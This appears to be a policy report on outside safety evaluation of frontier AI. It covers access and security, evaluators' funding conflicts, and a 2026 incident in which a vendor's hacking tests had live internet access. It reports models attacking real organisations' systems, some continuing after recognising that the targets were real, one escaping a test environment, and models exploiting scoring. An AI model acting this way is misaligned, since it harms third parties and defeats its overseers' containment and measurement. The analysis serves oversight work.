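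OpenAI's playbook says less about the reasons for secrecy. It recommends that evaluators report the version they tested, the tools and budget they gave it, and their checks for misleading results, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". This exception is sensible for instructions that could help someone build a weapon. But the playbook doesn't say who decides whether a concern is serious enough, so a lab could also use it to withhold embarrassing details.

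Hurel and colleagues give the fullest account of the security risks. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, published their study with support from Google, and 39 experts contributed. They warn that someone with an evaluator's access could train a copycat model on large numbers of the original model's answers, or learn enough about the training method to reproduce it. Stolen passwords, and accounts that stay open after a test ends, make every other risk worse. Permission to alter a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access. Ordinary querying is among the least dangerous overall, but still carries a high risk that someone will find a way past the safeguards.

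Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of these threats are hypothetical, and most of their real examples don't involve evaluators. One that comes close is the leak of Meta's LLaMA model. Meta sent the model to approved outside researchers in 2023, and its weights soon appeared on a file-sharing network. That leak is a good argument against sending weights to evaluators, but it is weak evidence about the risk of letting them work on a model that stays on the lab's servers.

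### Which limits could secure access remove?

Labs could remove much of the risk of weight theft by giving evaluators AL2 or AL3 tools through a controlled interface. Evaluators could then retrain the model or measure its internal activity without the weights ever leaving the lab. Some secrets could still leak, since word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. A secure enclave, which is a sealed computing environment, would better protect both the model and the evaluator's test. But Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves require everyone involved to be online at once, and that such privacy tools are still too inefficient to use reliably on very large computations.

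Confidential documents are easier to protect. Evaluators could read them on the lab's premises or through accounts that expire automatically and record which files are opened. Banks and drug companies already give inspectors access to sensitive material under similar controls, so trade secrets alone are a weak reason to withhold internal test reports altogether.

Hurel and colleagues recommend logging evaluators' sessions and reviewing their queries for signs of theft, but those logs would contain the secret test prompts that a no-retention policy is meant to protect. An independent party could hold the logs and open them only if it had evidence of misuse.

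Security technology can't give evaluators more time. Setting up deeper access takes staff away from other work, and a longer test may delay a release. Standard contracts and a single contact person at the lab would save some of that effort. More precise tools can partly make up for a short test, because word probabilities give a reliable estimate from fewer attempts. But during a longer test, the lab may keep changing the model until the evaluator's version is out of date. The lab can reduce this problem by also supplying the final release candidate, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5.

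Secure access also does not settle who controls the published findings. A lab has good security reasons to remove a working attack or a description of its security systems, but no comparable reason to rewrite the evaluator's conclusion. A contract could list the kinds of detail that the lab may remove, require the report to mark each cut, and leave the rest to the evaluator. Hurel and colleagues suggest that contracts should protect good-faith researchers from liability, and that evaluators should have to tell the developer about a dangerous ability within a fixed number of hours. This notice would give the lab time to fix the problem before the evaluator published.

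## Can an evaluator be independent of the companies that pay or own it?

Even an evaluator that is free to publish everything may have reasons to judge a lab leniently, because the lab may pay its fees, own part of it, decide whether to work with it again, or hire its staff. An evaluator with these ties can still report honestly, and independence doesn't prevent mistakes. But outsiders can rarely repeat a test done before a model's release, so they have to judge the result partly by who produced it.

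### Payment, ownership, repeat business and staff

A lab that pays for a test usually helps decide what the test covers. It might order a study of biology, where it expects a good result, and leave out hacking. Payment can also affect how an evaluator interprets unclear results. For example, an evaluator has to decide whether to count successes that came from exploiting the scoring, as some of GPT-5.4's did in METR's test. An evaluator working for a fee could persuade itself that the answer its client prefers is right.

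A lab that owns part of an evaluator shares in its profits and may help choose its directors. Even without being told to produce a favourable report, managers who know what the owner wants may never propose the test most likely to embarrass the lab. An investor with shares in both a lab and an evaluator has a similar but weaker interest, which outsiders are less likely to notice.

Even evaluators that charge nothing need labs to keep working with them, because they can't test an unreleased model without the lab's permission. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that evaluators "have to stay on [the companies'] good side". He thought that short testing periods and limited access stemmed from the same problem. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for regular outside audits of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues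 warn that this dependence could lead evaluators to soften critical conclusions.

METR acknowledges some of these effects in its own work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that the need for good working relationships with companies influenced the project's design and individual decisions. METR offered the companies a "silent exit option", which presumably let them withdraw without publicity. It was reluctant to contest redactions, and it sometimes held back an unflattering claim. It kept control of the final text, and sent companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. METR takes no money from AI companies, so refusing payment doesn't remove the pressure to stay on good terms with them.

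Staff who move between labs and evaluators bring useful knowledge. A former lab employee may know which of the lab's internal tests are weak or which questions it would rather avoid, but may also have friends at the lab or still own shares in it. An evaluator's employee who hopes for a job at the lab has a reason not to offend it. In late 2025 METR hired an economist who had most recently been a data scientist at OpenAI, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Such moves are ordinary in a small field and are not evidence of bias. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions.

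### What labs disclose about payment

The Future of Life Institute asked labs whether they had commissioned tests from independent organisations, defined as those with no financial or governance ties to the lab, and asked them to describe each evaluator's independence. In the answers published in July 2026, OpenAI listed AISI, CAISI and METR as having no financial ties to it and no material commercial dependency on it. It listed Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio only as having no governance ties, so it described only three of the six as independent in the Institute's sense.

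OpenAI offers all its outside assessors direct payment, free use of its models, or both, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results. That protects the fee for the current test but doesn't guarantee another contract. If an evaluator earned $500,000 per test and expected to test the lab's next four models, it would keep its current fee whatever it found, but it could still lose $2 million in future work by not being rehired.

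Labs give evaluators free use of a model through API credits, which pay for access through the lab's programming interface. OpenAI told the Institute that neither it nor its evaluators regard these credits as a financial incentive, because evaluators use them mainly for the tests. That view is fair for credits that cover a single test, since an evaluator shouldn't have to pay a lab to examine its product. It is less fair for credits for other research, which the evaluator would have to replace with its own money if the relationship ended.

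Google DeepMind also pays its testers. It told the Institute that it first checks their independence, including governance ties and commercial dependency, and has measures to stop payments from depending on their conclusions. It didn't say how much dependency would disqualify a tester. Anthropic and Meta left the question about independence blank.

None of the answers includes a sum of money, so readers can't tell whether a lab provides 2% of an evaluator's income or 60%. Evaluators may not be free to disclose the amounts. The contract excerpts OpenAI has published treat the agreement's terms as confidential, which appears to cover the fee.

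### How evaluators fund themselves

METR is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. However, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it free tokens. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so they do more than cover the cost of testing those companies' models.

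METR's founder wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual lab employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of its funding. METR's policy is now stricter, and its website rules out such donations. Indirect ties are harder to exclude, since a foundation or wealthy donor may also own shares in a lab.

AISI, which evaluates models itself, is one of METR's donors. OpenAI lists both as evaluators without financial ties to it. AISI's funding of METR matters little for their independence from OpenAI, but it could matter to a reader who treats agreement between the two as confirmation from unconnected sources.

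According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally asks for market rates because it thinks evaluators should be paid fairly. It refuses any fee that depends on the outcome, and any grant or investment from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a lab can't take part in evaluating it.

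Two months after publishing these rules, Apollo announced that it was leaving its non-profit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It had relied partly on philanthropy, including a $2,178,700 grant described in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support*. Apollo Research (2026) said that as a non-profit it could not meet the growing demand for its work. It raised money from investors led by the venture capital firm 50Y to build safety products, starting with software that monitors AI coding agents. Philanthropy still supports its governance work and some of its research.

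The new products create a conflict of interest that Apollo's published rules don't mention. Apollo wants to sell first to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, which may include labs whose models it evaluates. A harsh report could lose it a software sale. But evidence that coding agents deceive their users would increase demand for software that monitors them. Apollo could gain from either understating or overstating the danger, depending on the customer.

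Apollo tried to protect its mission by reserving the third and sixth board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders. These directors may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, known for his AI forecasts, holds the first of these seats. The board had three members when Apollo announced the change, so the other two could still outvote him.

Another evaluator, FAR.AI, gives a different reason for charging. According to its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*, it charges commercial developers market rates where practical so that it doesn't subsidise them. Governments and non-profits can get discounts. This is reasonable, because donors who pay for a safety test that a rich company would otherwise have bought save that company money and have less to spend on research nobody else will fund.

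### Meta and Scale AI

Meta and Scale AI have the closest ties of any lab and outside tester. In June 2025 Meta bought nearly half of Scale for about $14.3 billion. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its work on advanced AI, and kept a seat on Scale's board at the time.

Scale's other customers had reason to worry, because a company that supplies training data to a lab learns which skills the lab is trying to improve and how the lab describes a good answer. Within days, news organisations reported that Google, then Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. OpenAI was also ending its work with Scale, though it said it had begun doing so before the deal. Later reports conflict on whether either company is still a customer. Scale said it remained independent and that Meta would not get access to other customers' data.

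That assurance answered the rivals' main concern, confidentiality. Safety testing also raises the question of whether Scale would look for bad news about Meta, or publish it. Losing other large customers would make this conflict of interest worse, because Meta would then provide a larger share of Scale's income.

Scale later tested Muse Spark, a model built by the part of Meta that Wang leads, for resistance to harmful requests. When the Future of Life Institute asked about organisations with no financial or governance ties to the lab, Meta listed Scale, which has financial ties to Meta. It then skipped the question about each tester's independence. Meta may have taken the first question to mean any outside tester, as Google seems to have done when it listed testers it pays.

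Scale's test may still have been good. The company has years of experience with such work, and Meta has its own reasons to want to find faults before the public does. The result deserves about as much weight as one from Meta's own staff. Meta could make it more credible by asking an organisation it doesn't own to repeat a random sample of Scale's test cases. Apollo and Irregular also tested Muse Spark for Meta, but they examined different risks, so their results can't confirm Scale's.

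### Selling training data and tests to the same customer

Vendors that no lab owns can have a similar conflict of interest. Suppose a vendor earns $50 million a year from a lab for training data and $1 million for safety tests. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the data contract by three percentage points, the vendor's expected loss is $1.5 million, more than the whole testing fee.

The vendor might also gain by finding faults, because it can sell the data that corrects them. Scale describes this cycle of testing and further tuning as part of its services. Such a vendor would gain most by reporting many faults that more data could fix and few that might make the lab postpone the release. It has little incentive to conclude that the training method itself is flawed.

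Honest mistakes can also go unnoticed when the same vendor helps train and evaluate a model. If the vendor's annotators misunderstood part of the harm policy when they wrote training examples, the model may have learned their misunderstanding. Annotators from the same vendor could then judge its answers by the same mistaken standard. An unconnected vendor would be more likely to notice the mistake.

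American law limits this conflict of interest in finance by restricting the other services that auditors and credit rating agencies may sell to the companies they examine. A similar rule for AI would stop a vendor from testing models trained on its data. Labs could follow such a rule voluntarily without much difficulty, since several large vendors compete for their business and a lab could buy training data from one and tests from another.

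### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence that payment can distort outside testing, and that a different arrangement can help, comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there with a high potential for pollution had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the factory's air and waste water, and sent a report to the state regulator.

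The system had many safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, limited each team to 15 factories and could ban those who filed false reports. No audit firm could examine the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories chose and paid their auditors, and some auditors would sell a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). This was less than it cost to take the measurements, so at least some auditors probably never took them.

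The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. The 240 factories in the control group continued to hire their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors 45,000 rupees per factory from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Factories in the control group paid about 24,000 on average.
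- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per factory, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To measure accuracy, the researchers subtracted the repeat reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and divided the result by the standard deviation of the repeat readings. They then averaged these gaps:

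accuracy score = (average gap for water pollutants + average gap for air pollutants) / 2

A score of zero meant the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings on average, and a negative score meant the auditor reported too little pollution.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges make the same checks on a sample of control factories. At those factories, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory met the legal standard. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. According to a summary of the study by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the standard for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly 6%.

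Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, which let the researchers compare each firm's reports under the two systems. The same firms reported more truthfully when the factory could neither choose them nor set their pay, so the false reports can't be blamed on a few dishonest firms that the new system happened to exclude.

About six months after the last audit, average pollution was also lower, by 0.21 standard deviations, among factories in the group with the new system. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

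The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that each depends on the others. If factories had still chosen their own auditors, an auditor known for leniency would have attracted customers despite the repeat checks. Without the checks, a factory could have bribed its assigned auditor. Duflo and colleagues also found non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy improved reports further in the second year.

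### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, usually charge the borrowers they rate. A 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, summarised by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency charged the companies, and the other charged the investors who use the ratings. The gap between their ratings was larger where the first agency seemed to have more business at stake. Differences between companies can't explain the basic gap, since both agencies rated the same ones. But nobody assigned the payments at random, and companies that bring an agency more business may also be harder to rate.

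Researchers could make a similar comparison for AI. Irregular, AISI and CAISI all tested GPT-5.5's hacking skills, and OpenAI lists only the two government institutes as having no financial ties to it. If paid evaluators consistently reported less danger than unpaid ones across many models, and the gap was widest for those most dependent on the lab, that would be good evidence of bias. The evaluators would have to run some of the same tests under the same conditions, because differences in method could otherwise produce the gap.

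### Where AI differs

AI evaluations are harder to check than pollution audits. An auditor in Gujarat had to report a pollutant concentration, which another team could measure again with the same equipment. AI evaluators often have to invent the test, and two good teams can disagree about whether a model that refused a task was unable to do it or was hiding its ability. Repeat checks would catch an evaluator who made up a result but would be less effective against one who chose an easy test.

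Gujarat's law required factories to have an audit, and the regulator could close those that didn't comply. But most outside tests of AI models have depended on the lab's consent, so a lab that disliked its assigned evaluator could refuse to take part. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, and some subjects have very few specialists. Random assignment achieves little if only one organisation can do the work.

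AI evaluators may also be more honest than Gujarat's auditors were. Many joined the field because they worry about dangerous AI, and they publish research under their own names. There is no public evidence that a specialist evaluator has invented a result for a lab. The Gujarat experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often AI evaluators distort their findings, but it does show that certification, rotation and the threat of a ban can all fail when a company chooses and pays its own examiner.

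### Reputation, contracts and the cost of refusing money

Defenders of payment by labs say that evaluators need to protect their reputations, because one that cleared a dangerous model would lose the trust of governments, other labs and its own staff. This is a serious deterrent where the truth is likely to come out. Anyone can test a public model after release, and a bad enough failure will make the news. The deterrent is much weaker for findings about early versions or helpful-only models, which outsiders never see. A reputation for leniency can also attract clients, as it did in Gujarat, where factories looked for lenient auditors.

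Specialist evaluators have some protection from pressure by the labs that pay them because they are hard to replace. If a lab drops Apollo after a critical report, people will also ask why Apollo's name has disappeared from the system card. Annotation vendors are less protected because they have more competitors.

Contracts can also help. A lab can agree to pay a fixed fee in advance, whatever the result, and give up the right to change the conclusions. Credit rating agencies made a similar change in 2008, when a deal with Andrew Cuomo, then attorney general of New York, obliged them to collect their fees in advance. Labs could also commit to several years of tests at once, so that one harsh report wouldn't endanger the evaluator's next job. The evaluator could then report freely for most of the contract, though the pressure would return as the contract neared its end.

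Refusing industry money makes it harder for METR to hire, as its founder acknowledges. To assess a lab's safety arguments, METR needs researchers who could otherwise work at a lab, and it has to compete with the labs' rapidly rising pay. She says growing the team is the main limit on publishing more and better research, and that fundraising limits hiring to some degree.

Tests are also becoming more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, based on serious, unpublished software flaws. He said one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. At those prices, Apollo's entire grant of about $2.2 million from Open Philanthropy would buy between 21 and 43 of them, with nothing left for staff. An independent evaluator without the money for good tests may therefore miss more problems than a well-funded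 one with a conflict of interest.

A mix of evaluators that labs pay and evaluators that refuse labs' money is therefore better than either alone. The paid evaluators can cover more models and risks, while the unpaid ones can check the most important results. This works only if readers know which evaluators labs pay, and if the unpaid ones get enough access to do the checking.

### Other ways to pay

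Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the tested company, including payments from insurers, pools of money run by regulators, industry-wide charges, and payments from businesses that use AI in sensitive work. They don't recommend any one alternative because there is little evidence about how well these arrangements work. The Gujarat experiment is one of the few direct tests, in any industry, of replacing payment by the company under review.

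The paper argues that insurers deserve particular attention. An insurer that has to pay for the damage a model causes wants an accurate estimate of the risk, not a flattering one. Two of the paper's 48 authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which may have an interest in that conclusion, although the paper notes that not all its authors endorse every claim. Insurers also have a financial interest in accuracy only up to the most they would have to pay. If a policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer has no financial reason to distinguish a $1 billion disaster from a far worse one. Business customers' interest in accuracy is similarly limited. A hospital would pay to find out whether a model gives safe medical advice, but probably not to find out whether it could help someone make a weapon.

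A common fund could cover the risks that no single customer would pay for. Each lab would contribute in proportion to its revenue, and an independent body would choose the evaluators and set their fees, so no lab could reward or punish an evaluator by changing what it paid. If labs with combined annual revenue of $100 billion paid 0.1% of it, the fund would receive $100 million a year, which is of the same order as AISI's annual budget of £66 million.

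The independent body could assign evaluators at random where several were qualified. It would have to exclude any with ties to the lab, such as Scale in Meta's case. For subjects with only one or two suitable teams, it could spend some of the money on training more. A team new to a lab would need more time to prepare than one that has worked with it for years and knows its systems. The body could limit this extra preparation by assigning each evaluator for two or three models at a time.

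Repeat tests could begin without a fund. If an evaluator softened the results of ten tests and a second team repeated a random 20% of all the evaluator's tests, the chance of repeating at least one of those ten would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The lab would have to keep the tested version of the model available and give the second team the same access. Because models' answers vary between runs, the teams would also need to agree beforehand how large a difference counts as a disagreement.

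Disclosure would be cheaper still. Every published evaluation could list what the lab paid, the value of any free use of its models, what else the evaluator or vendor sells to the lab, and what share of its income comes from the lab. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial relationships to be mandatory. Labs could start before any law requires it by no longer keeping fees secret in their contracts.

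## What happened when one vendor's error affected four labs?

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Irregular, a specialist evaluator, had built the tests for all four labs. The models were supposed to attack isolated, simulated networks, but the test environment had a working internet connection, and nobody noticed until July.

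### The company and the faulty tests

Dan Lahav, a former AI researcher, founded Irregular in 2023. The company was previously called Pattern Labs, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026). The Indian Express reports that it is based in Tel Aviv, has roughly 45 employees and has raised about $80 million from investors including Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures.

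Irregular's tests include capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information (the flag). Some tasks are impossible, and on those Irregular scores the model on the methods it tries. Before a release, Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations on the new model and at least one other for comparison, usually within 48 to 72 hours. Labs switch off their filters for these tests, so the closed network is the main protection for people outside the test.

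Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, focuses on one scenario, in which a model helps a malicious employee access an invented company's confidential data. The engineers checked that the company's name was not already in use, but missed a little-known website with a matching address. Most models attacked the simulated company as intended, but in a handful of runs they attacked the real one.

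Irregular attributes all the labs' disclosures to this single scenario, which doesn't fit everything Anthropic found. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that each incident came from a different scenario and that the matching name played a part in only one. The common factor was an internet connection that the models had been told did not exist.

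| Lab | Date of the tests | Public disclosure | Reported effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2026, and from April | 30 July, with a fourth incident added in September | Access to several hundred rows of one company's data and deletion of records; harmful code that ran on 15 real systems; break-ins at other organisations |
| OpenAI | Not given | 4 August | Break-in at a real website |
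| Meta | Early July | 5 August | Access to information and changes to a website's database |
| Google | May | 18 September | Access to three companies' systems, without damage according to Google |

Meta's test date comes from EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026), and Google's details come from Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). The victims in the table can't be added up to get a total, because Irregular says that models from several customers attacked the same website.

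### From discovery to disclosure

Anthropic appears to have found the problem first. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed a separate incident, in which its models escaped from one of its test environments and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests and stopped all of them. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to contact the organisations. The two it could reach at the time had not noticed anything.

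*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports instead that Irregular warned the developers in late July. Both accounts can be right. OpenAI (2026) says that Irregular notified it on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had contacted Irregular, and Irregular says it contained the problem "after working with one of our customers". Most likely, Anthropic told Irregular, which then warned the others.

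Meta's and Google's accounts are vaguer. Meta said Irregular notified it immediately after the incident, according to Financial Express' *How Meta's AI breached a real-world corporate network*. Since the test took place in early July, Meta probably meant immediately after Irregular learned of the incident. Google said it detected its incidents in July, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*, but this doesn't establish whether a warning from Irregular prompted it to look.

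The public learned of the four cases over seven weeks. Irregular said in August that it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment publicly before publishing its account. But Google did not comment until September, after a report in The Wall Street Journal. Until then, anyone who relied on Irregular's statement would have thought that all the affected labs were publicly known.

Anthropic's first count was incomplete too. In a letter of 2 September, US congressman Casar (2026) asked whether the company could now confirm that there had been only three incidents. Later that month Anthropic reported a fourth, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the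 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR, which gives it more access than most outside evaluators get.

### Divided responsibility for monitoring

Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew the connection was open, and blames a misunderstanding between them. Either company could have tested the connection before starting, or read the logs more thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally used software to review only a sample of transcripts later. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its wider security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those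 run by third parties.

Irregular argues that this kind of monitoring is hard. A model in a hacking test is supposed to attack things, so ordinary security software flags almost everything it does. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps.

Even a rate that low is too high for tests on this scale. At one incident per 10,000 runs, ten series of 5,000 runs would have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one incident. A monitor can catch this fault without judging every attack, because any successful contact with an outside address is a reason to stop on a network that should have no internet connection.

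An incident at AISI shows how much monitoring can help. AISI had deliberately given models internet access in a test that began on 25 July, and recorded 19 actions that went beyond what it had authorised. Its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The two cases aren't fully comparable, because AISI's involved no hidden connection, but three days is much shorter than the months that Irregular's fault lasted.

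American politicians have asked the labs to account for their own part. Casar asked who at Anthropic or Irregular, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs, and complained that Anthropic hadn't told him in its earlier reply. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's containment and monitoring, and how it decides to reduce a model's safeguards for a test. These are fair questions, because the labs had agreed to run the models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic later found that the filters on one of its public models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it first reported.

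### Four customers of one small company

When labs share a supplier, faults are rarer but each one affects more labs. Suppose each evaluator has a 5% chance of making an error like this in a given year. If four labs use four unconnected evaluators, there is about a 19% chance that at least one lab is affected, but only a 1 in 160,000 chance that all four are. If they all use the same evaluator and the same faulty environment, there is a 5% chance that all four are affected. The average number of affected labs is the same in both cases.

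A shared fault is also harder to spot by comparing labs' results. An unexpected internet connection might raise a model's score by giving it extra information, or lower the score by sending the model after the wrong target. If only one lab's tests had the fault, its results might look odd beside the others', but they wouldn't stand out if every lab's tests had it.

When labs share a vendor, though, one lab's discovery can quickly protect the rest. OpenAI heard from Irregular two days after Anthropic reported the problem. If each lab had used a different evaluator, the others would have had to rely on Anthropic's public announcement, but they probably wouldn't have had the same fault.

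Labs could reduce the risk by using more evaluators, but few organisations can do this work, and a new one may make mistakes that Irregular has now learned to avoid. Giving existing evaluators more time might help sooner. At a Bloomberg conference in London on 3 November, Lahav said that Irregular had not configured the isolation controls for the tests, and cited time pressure. He also said Irregular fixed the problem that day, presumably meaning the day it learned of the problem, since the incidents stretch from January to July.

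### Supplier error or model misconduct?

At first the companies mostly described a setup mistake. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Google said it did not regard Gemini's behaviour as misalignment, meaning that the model had not acted against its developer's intentions in any deeper sense. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Constantin agrees, arguing that one badly configured environment shows a problem with managing suppliers, whereas four labs separately losing control of their models would show something about what the models can do.

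Good arguments support this view. The models were instructed to attack and were told in their prompts that they had no internet access. Hacking tests often contain realistic details, so a convincing target did not prove that anything had gone wrong. Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened on a properly closed network.

The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. An unreleased research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion, although it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript. Google says Gemini stopped in all three of its cases.

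Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. Anthropic tested this belief by editing the transcript to make it more obvious that the internet was real, then running the model again. Mythos 5 became more likely to mention possible harm, but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, it was willing to take severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

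By September, Anthropic had concluded that its models showed biased reasoning and recklessness, and that it had been wrong to rely so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. The earlier explanation was more flattering to Anthropic, which is some reason to believe the later one. Anthropic's later conclusion is hard to reconcile with Irregular's claim that the case reveals nothing notable about any particular model's behaviour. Irregular is probably right about the models' abilities, since the website was poorly protected and most leading models could have broken into it.

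The setup error let the models reach real systems, and the models' behavior determined how much harm they did. A lab should fix the network first, because that would have prevented every incident at Irregular and because a lab can't count on a model to notice an evaluator's mistake and stop. Anthropic's own pre-release tests had not revealed misconduct this serious, partly because none had combined conflicting evidence about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

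### Repairs and new contract terms

Irregular disabled the faulty evaluation and says it has added safeguards and expanded human review of what models do during tests. It has also set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about security. It plans to agree the details of each test with the customer in writing, and to recheck invented names before every run because people register new websites all the time. Irregular also promised a white paper on running such tests safely, but by 3 November it had not announced a publication date.

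Anthropic had resumed external cyber evaluations by 31 August. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow these practices:

- Run tests without internet access by default, and check the isolation before each evaluation.
- Have the model look for ways out of the environment beforehand, under close supervision.
- Confirm that the task has a solution, because models wander further when it doesn't.
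- State in the prompt what the model may and may not touch, as an instruction and not as a description of the environment.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and stop any run that goes out of bounds.

OpenAI said in August that it would review its own terms for outside testers, including the rules on isolation, monitoring and notification.

A commentary in SC Media proposes three additions to testing contracts. Evaluators would keep a dated record of each run, showing the environment version, the network rules, the permitted targets and the model's safeguards. They would have to notify every customer whose tests used a faulty configuration, even if the fault was found during another customer's test. Customers could also require the evaluator to check their past runs for that configuration.

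A record of which runs had internet access would have made Anthropic's review much easier, and Anthropic might have found the January incident in July. But the record has to show whether each run could actually reach the internet. Both companies believed the environment was closed, so a form filled in by hand would have repeated their mistake. An automatic connection test at the start of each run, with the result saved in the record, would be more reliable.

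The duty to notify customers would give labs a right to the kind of warning Irregular issued in late July. Confidentiality need not delay the warning, because an evaluator could describe the faulty configuration without naming the customer whose test exposed it. But the organisations that the models broke into have no contract with the lab or the evaluator, so none of these terms would entitle them to a warning.

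## What do laws and pledges require of outside evaluators?

Labs have mostly decided for themselves whether outsiders may test their models. Lawmakers began to limit that freedom in 2025 and 2026, but few of the new rules require a lab to have a model tested. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice commit to using outside evaluators, with two exceptions. California and New York require large developers to disclose how much outsiders were involved, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so. Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028, but the auditor will check whether the company follows its own safety rules and need not test any model.

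| Text | Who it covers | Outside work required | Independence and payment | What must be shared | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 | Signatories with the most advanced models | Tests by independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Company chooses the evaluator; the appendices set no rule on fees | Outside evaluations go in a report to the EU's AI Office | August 2025 |
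| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | None | No rule | Extent of third-party involvement in risk assessments | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | None | No rule | Same as SB 53 | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yearly audit against the developer's own safety framework | Developer chooses and pays; neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Same as SB 53, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
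| California SB 813 | Auditors seeking state approval | None | Market-rate fees allowed if they don't depend on the result | Approved auditors report yearly on methods and funding changes | 1 January 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone auditing compliance with state AI law | None | No interest likely to impair objectivity; no auditing one's own work | Registration details | Compulsory from 1 January 2029 |

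### The EU code and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model could do so if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. Regulators assume that a company following the code complies with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this a strong incentive to sign. The experts who led drafting for the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, republished by the Future of Life Institute, expected its duties to apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

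Appendix 3.5 requires independent outside evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, to test a model. The chapter lists four risks that every signatory must consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Evaluators need secure systems, expertise in the risk they are testing for and experience in testing models. Those who need access to trade secrets must agree to protect them.

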